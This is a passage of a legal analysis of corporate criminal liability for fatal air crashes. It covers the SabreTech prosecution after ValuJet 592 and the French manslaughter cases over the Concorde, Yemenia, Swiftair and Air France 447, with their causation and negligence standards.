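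The court was right to reject the prosecutors' reading, although Congress can hardly have meant to leave the aviation offence with almost nothing to punish when it extended it to recklessness in 1974. Dubina attributes the narrowing to Congress, but on his own account an agency caused it by altering the citations. Still, the words "under this part" were clear, and a court should not convict anyone on the basis of what Congress probably meant to prohibit. The agency could also have corrected the mistake easily. In December 1996, seven months after the crash, it added a reference to aviation law to one part of the regulations when it banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft.

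The prosecutors were warned before the trial that the reckless counts might fail. SabreTech asked the court to dismiss them, and a magistrate judge recommended doing so, but the trial judge, James Lawrence King, refused, and refused again after the prosecution had presented its evidence. *Justice Delayed*, an AviationPros commentary for the aviation trade, complains that the prosecutors "did not do their homework". This is only partly fair, because although more research would have shown them that the charge was weak, no federal offence then punished reckless breaches of these regulations, so they had no valid recklessness charge to bring. They could have charged wilful breaches alone, but the jury's verdicts suggest that they would have lost on the shipment itself.

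### How the training count survived

In count XXIII, the prosecutors charged SabreTech under section 5124 with wilfully breaking training rules. The rules were made under the same Act as section 5124, so the offence covered them. The prosecutors' remaining difficulty was proving wilfulness.

Prosecutors used SabreTech's manual, which contained instructions on handling and packing hazardous material. The appeals court reasoned that jurors could infer from it that the firm knew about the regulations and that it should tell its staff about them. Several employees testified that they had received no such training. The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict, so it did not have to decide whether it would have drawn the same inference.

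A manual alone is fairly weak evidence of wilfulness, because a firm may own one that nobody has read. But the accident report contains stronger evidence that SabreTech understood the problem. It had hired a specialist company, Dangerous Goods Consultants, to pack and label its hazardous shipments, and the stock clerk could call them when needed. But SabreTech kept no list of the hazardous items it handled, and staff relied on experience to recognise them. The specialists could not help if the clerk thought he was sending empty canisters. SabreTech's manager of maintenance training confirmed that the Miami facility had no programme to teach staff to recognise or ship hazardous materials. It had run a course on dangerous substances in the workplace, but this did not cover packing and shipping.

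The training count also avoided two problems that made the other charges difficult. The duty to train belonged to the employer, so prosecutors did not have to find a mechanic or clerk who had committed the offence. They also did not have to prove that the lack of training had caused the fire, because the offence was complete even if every aircraft landed safely. A legislature could write a similar duty for another industry, including AI development. The disadvantage is that the conviction established only that SabreTech had illegally failed to train its staff, and did not address whether it was responsible for the 110 deaths in the crash.

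### The new sentence and the end of the firm

At the first sentencing, in August 2000, King had fined SabreTech $2 million and ordered it to pay $9,060,400 in restitution to the victims' families. The prosecutors had wanted a fine of $4.5 million, according to ABC News' *ValuJet Settlements Revealed*. After the appeal King could not order any restitution, because the restitution statute allowed it for the section 46312 convictions, which the appeal court had overturned, but not for the training offence under section 5124. The $2 million fine no longer stood either, because King had imposed it for all nine convictions.

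In August 2002 King fined SabreTech $500,000, the maximum for the remaining count, and placed it on probation for three years. The firm's lawyer put its net worth at minus $22 million, but King stood by his earlier finding that it could pay, according to CBS News' *Fine Levied In ValuJet Crash*. Probation could hardly change how SabreTech treated hazardous cargo, since it had stopped repairing aircraft in June 1999. FreightWaves' *Federal Judge Fines SabreTech for Poor Hazmat Training* reports that the company had sold its assets shortly before the indictment. Its parent company, Sabreliner, stayed in business and paid SabreTech's legal bills.

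The lawyer, Martin Raskin, said that SabreTech had "died a corporate death from the weight of the accusations". The accusations after the crash may well have driven customers away, but the prosecution cannot have been the only cause of the firm's closure, because it closed before the grand jury charged it.

The loss of the restitution order mattered less to the families than its size suggests. ABC News reported that by July 2000 insurers had already paid $262 million to settle all but two of the relatives' claims, including $151 million from SabreTech's insurer. The criminal fine was smaller than the FAA's civil fine, which Aviation Week's *SabreTech reports that the FAA has agreed to reduce the company's civil fine* gives as $1.75 million, reduced from $2.25 million.

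### Florida's murder charges

Florida prosecutors had separately charged SabreTech in July 1999 with 110 counts of third-degree murder, 110 of manslaughter and one of illegally transporting hazardous waste. Third-degree murder in Florida is an unintended killing during certain other felonies. According to Time, the state's theory was that the unlawful transport of hazardous waste made the deaths murder and manslaughter. The murder charges therefore also depended on the breach of another law, but unlike any of the federal counts, they treated the deaths themselves as the crime.

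In December 2001, five weeks after the federal appeal ruling, SabreTech pleaded no contest to a single hazardous-materials charge. A defendant who pleads no contest accepts a conviction or punishment without admitting guilt. Under the deal, the state dropped all 220 murder and manslaughter counts, so no jury considered them, and Sabreliner gave $250,000 each to an air safety group and the charity United Way. News On 6's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001) quotes the prosecutor, Gary Winston, who thought there was "little to be gained" from a trial. Even a murder conviction would have led only to a fine that SabreTech would never pay.

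Winston was right about the money, but some families wanted more. Laura Sawyer, whose grandparents died in the crash, told the court that SabreTech had shown "little regard for human life". A trial would have tested that claim in public, but it might have ended in an acquittal. The deal at least produced a formal acknowledgement that SabreTech's "errors and omissions, along with those of others, contributed to the crash". Raskin still denied that anyone had committed a crime.

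### Congress closes the gap

Congress changed both federal statutes in August 2005, nearly four years after the appeal ruling. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Transporting hazardous material*, it amended section 46312 to refer to the hazardous-materials chapter, so the recklessness offence now covers regulations made under either statute. A 2000 amendment had already established that prosecutors under this section need not prove the defendant knew the regulation existed.

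Congress also rewrote section 5124 to punish reckless as well as wilful breaches. The U.S. Code defines recklessness as "deliberate indifference or conscious disregard" to the consequences of one's conduct. It may matter to a company's managers that the maximum prison sentence rises from five years to ten if the breach involves a release of hazardous material that kills or injures someone.

A prosecutor bringing charges over the same shipment today could therefore use either section for the reckless counts. SabreTech's legal defence would fail, and the court would have to consider whether the evidence proved recklessness.

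### "Mistakes" or crimes?

Dubina went further than his court's decision when he remarked that SabreTech's personnel had made mistakes but committed no crimes. The court voided the reckless counts because they were based on the wrong regulations. It expressly left open whether the evidence proved recklessness, which SabreTech had disputed. The court also observed that nobody at SabreTech had meant to kill the passengers, which is true but irrelevant, because none of the carriage charges required that intention.

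The remark is also hard to reconcile with a judgment that upheld a criminal conviction. It makes sense only if "personnel" means the individual workers, who made the mistakes, while the firm committed the crime of failing to train them.

The prosecutors had good evidence that people at SabreTech knew the generators were dangerous. The work card carried a warning about the heat, and the new generators arrived in boxes with hazard labels. The mechanic who signed for the first aircraft had seen some of them go off. The one who signed for the second had worked with them at a previous job and knew the danger. According to the FAA, SabreTech had also returned oxygen generators to another airline, VASP, in 1995 and May 1996, with shipping tickets that identified them correctly but did not describe them as hazardous. This makes it harder to blame the ValuJet shipment on one clerk's wrong guess.

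But most of the people who knew about the danger did not send the boxes. The mechanics may have thought that somebody would make the generators safe or dispose of them. The clerk arranged the shipment, and if he honestly believed that the generators were empty, he was careless rather than reckless. To show that any one person had knowingly taken the risk, the prosecutors would have needed someone who knew both that the generators were live and that they were going on an aircraft. Otherwise they would have had to combine what different employees knew, as in the Bank of New England case, or argue that managers were indifferent to what left the building.

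The managers' indifference is the more convincing basis for calling this a crime. SabreTech had no procedure for identifying hazardous boxes and no training in recognising them, and, on Taber's account, a supervisor ignored a direct question about the caps. A jury could reasonably call that reckless, although much of the evidence also fits negligence. Lopez reported that Florida's prosecutors said the crash "was preventable. It was a crime", but a preventable death may result from negligence alone, which would not have been enough for any of the federal charges.

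## How French courts decide whether a company's fault caused the deaths

If French law had applied to the crash of ValuJet 592, prosecutors could have charged SabreTech over the deaths themselves on evidence of negligence alone, but they would have had to prove that its fault certainly contributed to the deaths. French courts have applied this test to three foreign airlines. They convicted Yemenia and Swiftair, whose own crews were flying the aircraft that crashed, and eventually acquitted Continental, whose aircraft had dropped a piece of metal in the path of a Concorde.

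### The elements of the offence

Article 221-6 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to cause someone's death through clumsiness, imprudence, inattention, negligence or the breach of a safety duty imposed by statute or regulation. An individual risks three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, according to the textbook *Les infractions en droit pénal spécial*. A company risks a fine of up to five times that amount. The prosecutor has to prove a fault, a death and a causal link between them. After an air crash nobody disputes the deaths, so the trial is about the fault and the causal link.

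An airline can follow every regulation and still be negligent, because breaking a regulation is only one of the listed faults. Article 121-3 requires the normal care that someone with the defendant's duties, skills, powers and resources would take. A court can therefore expect more of an airline with a training department and a file of incident reports than of a single mechanic.

### What certain causation requires

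The court must be certain that the company's fault contributed to the deaths, however large or small the contribution. A company's negligence can therefore count even if a pilot later made a worse mistake. The judges in the flight 447 appeal rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the accident (Cour d'appel de Paris, *Les fautes retenues*, 2026).

The test is hardest to meet when the fault is an omission, because the court has to decide what would have happened if the company had acted. In the earlier example of the gas cylinder, to connect the cancelled training course with the fatal fire, a prosecutor would have to prove that the course taught staff to fit valve caps, that the mechanic would have done as he was taught, and that a cap would have prevented the leak. If the mechanic already knew the rule and ignored it because the storeroom had run out of caps, the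 cancelled course made no difference. The court must acquit if it is uncertain whether the course would have prevented the fire.

Civil judges can award damages for the loss of a chance (*perte d'une chance*) when the defendant's fault deprived victims of a possibility of escaping harm. Criminal courts have no such intermediate option, and cannot convict a company if its fault only probably contributed to a death.

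### Why a company needs less fault than its managers

Before 2000, ordinary negligence was enough to convict anyone who had caused a death, directly or indirectly. The law of 10 July 2000, known as the *loi Fauchon*, raised the standard for individuals who cause harm indirectly. The text on the Assemblée nationale's website defines them as people who helped create the situation that made the harm possible, or did not take steps that would have prevented it. Prosecutors must prove that such a person either broke a specific safety rule in a manifestly deliberate way or committed a serious fault (*faute caractérisée*) that exposed others to a particularly grave risk of which the person could not have been unaware.

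The new paragraph applies only to *personnes physiques*, meaning human beings. Companies stayed under the old rule.

| Defendant | Caused the death directly | Contributed indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Ordinary negligence | Deliberate breach of a specific safety rule, or a serious fault creating a grave risk that the person could not have been unaware of |
| Company | Ordinary negligence | Ordinary negligence |

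The law does not define direct causation. A pilot who flies into a hillside is clearly a direct cause of the deaths, while a director who votes to cut the training budget is usually an indirect one. If the board in the cylinder example was careless but had no particular reason to expect a fire, none of the directors would be guilty of manslaughter. The company could be, because ordinary negligence by its board is enough.

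French courts have also had to decide when a fault is serious enough to convict an individual. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the Cour de cassation accepted in 2002 that such a fault could be an omission. In 2005, in the case over the Mont Blanc road tunnel fire, the criminal court in Bonneville held that a fault could become serious if it formed part of an accumulation of careless acts, or if the circumstances revealed indifference or a lack of rigour. A manager who ignored a series of incident reports might therefore be convicted even if ignoring one might not have been enough.

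Parliament narrowed the offence because it thought the old rule caught too many people with only a remote connection to an accident. Mayors in particular had complained of being prosecuted for accidents in their towns. A speaker at a colloquium of the Sénat (2006), the upper house, argued that people should still answer for careless killing, but the threat of prosecution should not paralyse every activity that carries some risk.

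This argument is weaker for companies, which cannot go to prison and can spread the cost of precautions over many customers. A company's fault is also nearly always indirect, because boards do not fly or repair aircraft. If prosecutors had to prove a graver fault against companies too, few of the French air crash cases would have been worth bringing. The drawback is that a mechanic who makes one careless slip can be convicted more easily than the executive who overworked him, although the executive had more time to think and more power to reduce the risk.

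### The metal strip and the Concorde

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde carrying 100 passengers to New York began its take-off from Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris. A Continental DC-10 had lost a strip of titanium on the same runway shortly before. The Concorde ran over the strip, which burst a tyre. Pieces of rubber hit the wing, a fuel tank ruptured, and the leaking fuel caught fire.

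The Concorde was by then going too fast to stop, according to DW's *Concorde verdict overturned* (2012). The pilots took off and tried to reach somewhere to land, but the plane crashed into a hotel within minutes, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

A welder, John Taylor, had made the strip during a Continental repair in Houston sixteen days earlier, to replace a worn part on one of the DC-10's engines. Prosecutors alleged that the airline's staff had fitted it badly and should not have used titanium. The industry normally used a softer metal such as aluminium, which would do less damage if it fell off.

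The trial opened in February 2010 at the criminal court in Pontoise, north-west of Paris. *Concorde Crash* (2011), an article by the law firm HFW, lists six defendants: Continental, Taylor, another Continental employee, two former managers of the Concorde programme at the manufacturer Aérospatiale, and a former director at the French civil aviation authority. Air France joined the case as a civil party and claimed €15 million.

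### Continental's account of the fire

Continental argued that the Concorde was on fire before it reached the strip. It said Air France technicians had failed to put back a metal part connected with the wheels, which caused a water deflector to break off and puncture the fuel tanks. Continental also alleged that the Concorde was overloaded. The court also considered whether the crew had overfilled a fuel tank when they moved fuel to balance the aircraft.

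Continental argued that the fire came first, which would mean that Taylor's repair did not cause the deaths, however careless it was. The court found that the evidence did not support this. It agreed that Air France had erred in letting the Concorde take off overweight, but found that the excess weight had not caused the crash. This error therefore could not have supported a conviction for the deaths, even if Air France had been a defendant.

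On 6 December 2010, the Pontoise court convicted Continental and Taylor of involuntary manslaughter and of causing injury, and acquitted the other four defendants. It fined Continental €200,000 and gave Taylor a suspended prison sentence of 15 months. According to the law firm CMS, the judge held that titanium was known to be too dangerous for aircraft tyres. Continental called the verdict "absurd" and complained that it protected French interests.

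That complaint has some force, because the court also found that Aérospatiale's staff had supervised the Concorde programme negligently for years. They had not taken the risk of fire seriously enough, despite a series of burst tyres that had damaged the wings. A company could have been convicted for this negligence, but under the law of 2000 the former managers could not, because they were individuals who had at most contributed indirectly to the deaths. Aérospatiale was not a defendant, perhaps because some of the conduct dated from before 1994, when French companies first became criminally liable.

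### Who had to pay in 2010

The court could still make Aérospatiale's successor, EADS, pay for the managers' negligence under civil law. It held EADS liable for 30% of the victims' damages because it found that the managers had deprived the victims of a chance of avoiding the accident. Continental was to pay the other 70%.

concordereference.fr's *Jugement n° 1* reproduces the final pages of the judgment, with the sum for each civil party. Ten individuals received about €187,000 in damages between them. The amounts ranged from €6,000 to €40,000, in some cases after the court had deducted advance payments. They are small because most of the families had settled their claims years before and were no longer asking for money. The court rejected one man's claim for damages because he had already settled it. It also awarded about €613,000 to a public health insurance fund for benefits that the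 fund had paid, and a symbolic €1 each to two trade unions.

The largest award went to Air France, which operated the Concorde. Continental alone had to pay the airline €500,000 for non-financial harm and another €500,000 for damage to its image, more than five times what the ten individuals received together. CMS thought that insurers might also use the ruling to reclaim from Continental and EADS tens of millions of euros that the insurers had already paid to victims.

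### Why the Versailles court acquitted Continental

Continental, EADS, Air France and the prosecutor all appealed. A French appeals court considers the facts again as well as the law, so the judges in Versailles reheard the argument about the fire. On 29 November 2012 they cleared Continental and Taylor of any crime. They still agreed with the trial court that the strip had caused the crash and that Taylor had ignored industry norms by using titanium, and they again rejected Continental's version of events, according to *French Court Clears Continental of Criminal Liability for 2000 Concorde Crash*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

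The judges acquitted Taylor and Continental because neither could have predicted the result. JURIST's *France court overturns conviction of Continental Airlines in Concorde jet crash* gives a similar reason, that Taylor could never have imagined such a small component causing such a disaster. The prosecution had therefore proved the causal link and a breach of good practice, but not that the breach was serious enough to be a crime.

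For Taylor, this reasoning fits the law of 2000 well. The strip led to the deaths through a long series of events that began when it fell off another company's aircraft. If his contribution was indirect, he could be convicted only if he had exposed others to a grave risk that he could not have been unaware of, and a welder who could not have imagined the danger does not meet that test.

Continental's acquittal is harder to explain, because a company needs only to have been negligent. Foreseeability still matters to negligence, and the outcome can depend on which danger the court considers. If titanium was known to damage tyres, as the trial judge had held, Taylor should have foreseen a burst tyre. He had less reason to know that on a Concorde a burst tyre could start a fatal fire. The Versailles judges apparently asked whether he could have foreseen the whole disaster. This was generous to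 Continental, because a tyre that bursts during take-off can endanger any airliner.

The Reuters report suggests that Continental was acquitted because the crash was unforeseeable, but an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, *Continental Concord crash conviction overturned by French court*, is also consistent with an acquittal on attribution. According to the AP, mistakes by Continental's mechanics were not enough to make the company legally responsible. A welder does not normally represent the company under article 121-2, so prosecutors would have needed to show that a director was negligent or that a manager with delegated powers had failed to supervise repairs. The reason for the acquittal matters for later cases because a company can lose the benefit of unforeseeability once an accident has happened, but the limits on attribution remain.

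The engineers who knew that burst tyres could damage a Concorde worked in France. The Versailles judges noted that nobody had modified the aircraft's wings and landing gear despite a string of incidents in the 1980s and 1990s, and they thought that "political pressure" had kept it in service too long. The Houston workshop knew about the titanium, but neither group knew both facts. French law has no equivalent of the American collective-knowledge doctrine, which combines what a company's employees separately know, and in any case these people worked for different organisations.

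Continental's lawyer, Olivier Metzner, said after the ruling that "finally we have the truth", although the court had rejected his client's account of the fire. The Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, also welcomed the acquittal. In its *Concorde Case Decision* (2012), its general counsel, Kenneth Quinn, said he was pleased that courts were recognising that "professional human error does not amount to criminal conduct". The Versailles ruling is narrower than that. French law still treats a careless mistake that directly kills someone as a crime, and the judges acquitted Taylor because of what he could not have foreseen, not because he was a professional.

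### Why Continental still had to pay

The Versailles court upheld the €1 million award to Air France as civil damages. It also held Continental civilly responsible for the crash, which let the victims obtain compensation from Continental.

Before the law of 2000, French judges treated criminal negligence and civil negligence as the same thing. If a criminal court found no negligence, the victim could not ask a civil court to find some. Judges who wanted victims to receive compensation therefore had a reason to convict people for trivial faults. The law of 2000 separated the two by adding article 4-1 to the Code of Criminal Procedure. A victim can sue for civil negligence even if there was no criminal negligence, according to the translation in French Business Law's *Article 4-1 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*. Under article 470-1 of the same Code, the criminal court that acquits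 a defendant can decide the claim for damages itself, so the victims do not have to start again elsewhere.

Both possible reasons for acquitting Continental also matter less in civil law. Someone who carelessly injures a stranger must generally pay for the harm even if they could not have foreseen its extent. An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees of any rank commit at work, so the victims did not have to show that a director had been negligent. They still had to prove that the strip caused the crash, and two courts had accepted that it did.

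Separating criminal from civil negligence makes it easier for judges to acquit, because the families do not lose their compensation. A conviction therefore adds less money than it once did. Families who continue with French prosecutions are mostly seeking a finding of guilt, and the Concorde families did not have one after twelve years.

### Yemenia and compliance with the rules

Yemenia flight 626 crashed into the Indian Ocean on 30 June 2009 as it approached Moroni, the capital of the Comoros, killing 152 of the 153 people on board. The only survivor was a 12-year-old girl. Many passengers had started in Paris or Marseille and changed aircraft in Sanaa, Yemen. In *Yemenia*, a written question to the transport minister, the French deputy Fruteau described the approach as a night manoeuvre in which pilots have to follow a set track by sight.

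Pilot errors led to the crash, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. But a Paris court convicted Yemenia of involuntary manslaughter and causing injury in September 2022 and fined it €225,000. The trade publication ch-aviation reports that the judges accepted that the airline had complied with the regulations in force at the time. They still found that serious lapses in its safety culture and training had contributed to the accident. The New Arab's *France court upholds Yemenia Airways crash verdict* (2024) reports that the Paris appeals court upheld the conviction and the fine on 10 September 2024. The appeals court also ordered the airline to display the judgment for two months at the Paris and Marseille airports.

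American prosecutors could not have built a case like SabreTech's on these findings, because that kind of case requires a breach of safety rules. The French offence can apply even to a company that followed them. This is useful where the rules are out of date or an industry has few of them, but it can also be unfair. A company may learn only after a crash that its training was not good enough. The judges who decide this know how the flight ended, and hindsight makes almost any gap in training look careless.

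The requirement of certain causation reduces this risk, because a prosecutor must connect any weakness in a company's training records with what the pilots did wrong. "Safety culture" is a poor basis for this connection, because it may affect everything an airline does without explaining any particular mistake. Training is a better basis, because if the pilots mishandled an unusual approach at night, for example, a court can ask whether the airline had taught them to fly it.

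### Swiftair and the missed training session

The Swiftair prosecution shows in more detail how a court can connect training with a crash. Air Algérie had hired an MD-83 airliner and its Spanish crew from Swiftair, so Swiftair was responsible for training the pilots. On the night of 24 July 2014, the aircraft was flying from Ouagadougou, in Burkina Faso, to Algiers, and the crew did not switch on the anti-icing system as they crossed a stormy area over Mali. Ice crystals blocked pressure sensors in the engines, whose automatic controls then reduced power. The aircraft slowed, the crew did not react properly, and it stalled and crashed, killing all 116 people on board.

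The trial took place in Paris in March 2026. *Ouagadougou-Alger*, an AFP report carried by Boursorama, sets out the prosecution's evidence about the pilots. The captain had missed a compulsory refresher session on anti-icing. Both pilots were seasonal workers who had recently returned after several months without flying. The prosecutor, Valentine Géraud, argued that negligence in their training had led to the accident.

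On 28 September 2026 the court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000. ABC Color's *Francia condena a 225.000 euros a la española Swiftair por siniestro aéreo* (2026) reports that the presiding judge found "general negligence" in the pilots' training, which had contributed to their failure to react properly when the sensors froze. The court held that Swiftair's negligence had certainly contributed to the accident, and ordered it to pay about €300,000 to the associations that had joined the case as civil parties.

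Swiftair disputed both the fault and the causal link. It argued that its training met the regulations then in force, a defence that had already failed for Yemenia. It also blamed technical defects and inadequate manuals from Boeing, which had owned the aircraft's original manufacturer since 1997. The court rejected this argument. Even inadequate manuals would not necessarily have cleared Swiftair, because an accident can have more than one cause.

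The best point Swiftair's lawyers made was that nobody would ever know what the pilots had said to each other, because investigators had been unable to use one of the flight recorders. The pilots may have discussed the anti-icing system and decided against using it. If so, it is less certain that a refresher session would have changed what they did.

The missed session is still strong evidence, because it covered the same system that the crew failed to use. Without it, the prosecution would have had to rely more on the pilots' seasonal contracts and months without flying. Many pilots fly safely after a long break, so those facts alone would not have established certain causation. Missing the session also points to a fault by the company, because an airline can keep a pilot off the schedule until he completes compulsory training.

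In Paris, Swiftair also relied on Spain's 2016 decision to close the case, and its lawyers called the French investigation botched. Sébastien Busy, a lawyer for most of the victims' families, accused the company of trying everything to avoid a trial in France. The two countries' disagreement may reflect different laws as much as different readings of the evidence, since Spain's decision not to try anyone does not establish that Swiftair's training was adequate.

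Swiftair told AFP that it regretted the verdict but did not say whether it would appeal. If it does, new judges will re-examine the training records and the causal link, just as the Versailles court re-examined the Concorde case.

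## Air France and Airbus from acquittal to conviction over flight 447

In the Swiftair case, prosecutors could point to a compulsory session that the captain had missed, but all three pilots of Air France flight 447 had practised the loss of reliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the previous six months. When the readings failed over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, the two pilots at the controls stalled the aircraft within about a minute, and all 228 people on board died. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023 because it was not certain that the companies' carelessness had contributed to the crash. The appeals court convicted both in 2026 after finding that it certainly had.

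### From frozen probes to a stall

The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) reconstructs the flight from its two recorders, which search teams raised from the ocean floor almost two years after the crash. The Airbus A330 had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Shortly after 2 a.m. Universal Time the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The co-pilot flying was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while his colleague had 4,479. They were cruising at 35,000 feet near the top of a slightly turbulent layer of cloud.

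An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, external tubes that face the oncoming air. The faster it flies, the higher the pressure in the tubes. Just after 2.10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes. The pressure in them fell, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic engine control did too. The flight controls also switched to a back-up mode in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift.

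At this point nothing was wrong except the speed readings. In a simulation where the pilot did not touch the controls, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side but its height changed little. The procedure for flying without reliable speeds also called for the crew to set a known nose angle, in this case about 5 degrees, and a known thrust setting, which together keep the aircraft safe while the crew looks up more exact values.

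The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the procedure. The aircraft climbed and slowed. The other co-pilot told the one flying several times to descend, and he lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain came back, it was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised.

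The stall warning stopped at about the same time, after sounding for 54 seconds. The computers were designed to disregard the angle of attack when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and they could not trigger the warning without it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

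The BEA concluded that the pilot's inputs had destabilised the aircraft and that the crew never recognised the stall. It also gave possible reasons for their failure. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to use the airspeed procedure there. The cockpit displays did not clearly show that the speeds disagreed, and there was no visual confirmation of the stall warning. Airlines, Airbus and the regulators had also failed to notice that crews were not using the procedure. Each side in the later trials could therefore find support in the investigation.

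### The earlier incidents

A330s had given false speed readings before flight 447. In 2001 the French aviation regulator had ordered airlines to replace the original probes, probably because of ice crystals or water inside them. Flight 447 had one of the approved replacement models, made by Thales. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents on A330s and similar A340s in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes in cruise. Nine happened in 2008 and three in early 2009.

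Airbus classified the failure as "major", assuming that airlines had trained their crews in the procedure. This rating did not oblige it to notify the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates Airbus's designs. In September 2008 EASA received a letter, through the French regulator, from the head of Air Caraïbes. Two of his A330s had lost their speed readings, and he had decided to fit a newer Thales probe to all of them.

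EASA then asked Airbus for a review. In December Airbus presented 17 cases since 2003, but it could not explain why there had been so many that year. On 30 March 2009 EASA concluded that the newer probe did not have to be compulsory. Air France was replacing its probes anyway, and finished the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

The BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in detail and found no sign that any of the crews had used the airspeed procedure. This is a serious criticism of Airbus, whose safety rating depended on crews using it. But all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, so the companies could argue that flight 447 crashed because of what its own pilots did.

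### How the prosecutors changed their position

In major French cases, investigating judges gather the evidence and decide whether to order a trial. The judges dismissed this case on 29 August 2019, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The appeals court overruled them on 12 May 2021 and sent both companies for trial. The Connexion's *Airbus and Air France cleared over plane crash that killed 228 people* reports that the trial ran from 10 October to 8 December 2022 and that both companies pleaded not guilty.

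*French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (Lec'hvien, 2023) reported that prosecutors at that trial recommended against conviction. The acquittal on 17 April 2023 could have ended the criminal case, because a civil party in France can appeal only over damages. But ten days later the *parquet général*, the prosecution office attached to the appeals court, appealed. At the second trial, from 29 September to 27 November 2025, prosecutors asked for convictions and the maximum fines. They also accused Air France of "indecency" and of never offering the families a sincere word of comfort, according to Boursorama.

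A different office had taken over the case, which helps explain the reversal, but the change is still awkward for a prosecution that has to prove causation with certainty. Airbus (2026) pointed out after its conviction that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' earlier submissions, the dismissal of 2019 and the acquittal of 2023. This disagreement does not make the conviction wrong, since only the judges who decide the case have to be certain, but it does suggest that the evidence allowed more than one reasonable conclusion.

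On 21 May 2026 the appeals court, presided over by Sylvie Madec, found Air France and Airbus guilty in a ruling of more than 400 pages. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, for all 228 deaths combined, and ordered them to pay all the costs of the proceedings.

### The faults each court found

Both courts found that the companies had been careless. In 2023 the trial court found four acts of imprudence or negligence by Airbus. Firstpost's *France* names two of them, failing to replace certain probes that seemed to freeze more often and withholding information from airlines. For Air France, Firstpost counts two acts of imprudence in how the airline distributed a note about the probes to its pilots, while Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) counts one. The reports may differ only in how they counted, if both faults concerned the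 same note.

The Cour d'appel de Paris published a more detailed list of faults in 2026, with reasons for thinking that each one mattered. The last column of the table shows the related findings from 2023. Press reports name only some of those findings, so a dash does not mean that the first court rejected the fault.

| Company | Fault found in 2026 | What could have happened otherwise, according to the appeals court | Related finding in 2023 |
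|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure | The crew could have reacted correctly | – |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure introduced before the accident | The crew could have recovered the aircraft | – |
| Airbus | Rating the failure "major" instead of "hazardous" | EASA could have required new procedures and training, and the aircraft could have been grounded | Certain probes not replaced |
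| Airbus | Failing to inform airlines properly | Airlines could have improved their training sooner | Information withheld |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The crew could have dealt with the failure | – |
| Air France | Making poor use of its own crews' reports from 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed | Note to pilots poorly distributed |

The 2026 list of faults does not include the failure to replace the probes as a separate item. Proving that this failure contributed to the crash would have been difficult, because the newer probes might have frozen too. Thales had found in February 2009 that the newer model performed better in ice, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets at high altitude.

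The appeals court's criticism of Airbus for not informing airlines needs some qualification. According to the BEA, Airbus gave about ten presentations on unreliable airspeed at its conferences between 1998 and 2008. The last covered the risk of stalling at high altitude and the effect of surprise on pilots. But the incidents they analysed mostly happened during take-off, climb, descent or landing, so an airline could have attended every presentation without learning how often probes were now freezing in cruise.

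The appeals court faulted Air France partly for how it handled pilots' safety reports and for its inadequate response, which included a note from its flight safety department. The BEA had also criticised such a note because it associated buffet, a heavy shaking of the aircraft, with flying too fast as well as with an approaching stall. On an A330, buffet occurs only near a stall, so a pilot who believed the note might have slowed down when he needed to speed up.

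### Why the courts disagreed about causation

In 2023, the judges acquitted Air France and Airbus because "no certain causal link" between the errors and the accident "could be proven" (quoted in DW's *France*, 2023), but they still held the companies liable in civil law. These decisions are compatible if the judges thought that better information and training would have improved the passengers' chances of survival but might not have saved them.

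Madec criticised the first court for overlooking the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Boursorama reports that she and her court thought the crash could be understood only as a "dynamic process", the result of faults that had accumulated over a long time. Her court therefore began with the incidents and decisions of earlier years, and treated the pilots' behaviour as one of their consequences.

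The two courts may also have disagreed about what had to be certain. The appeals court found, in almost the same words for every fault, that each had contributed indirectly but certainly to creating the situation that allowed the deaths to happen. This wording resembles the definition of indirect causation in the law of July 2000. That definition can be read to require certainty only that the company helped to put an unprepared crew in a dangerous situation or, more strictly, that a properly prepared crew would have survived.

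A good practical argument supports the looser reading. Nobody can ask dead pilots what they would have done with different training, so a court that required an answer could hardly ever convict a company of failing to train or warn them. But almost any omission before an accident helps in some sense to create the situation. If that were enough, the requirement of certain causation would no longer protect a company whose mistakes made no difference. The appeals court does not seem to have gone that far, because it also explained how each missing precaution could have helped.

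A court could be practically certain that Airbus's negligence had contributed to the deaths without being certain that any particular fault had. If each of Airbus's four faults had a 70% chance of having made the difference between a crash and a safe landing, and these chances were independent, the chance that none of them mattered would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%.

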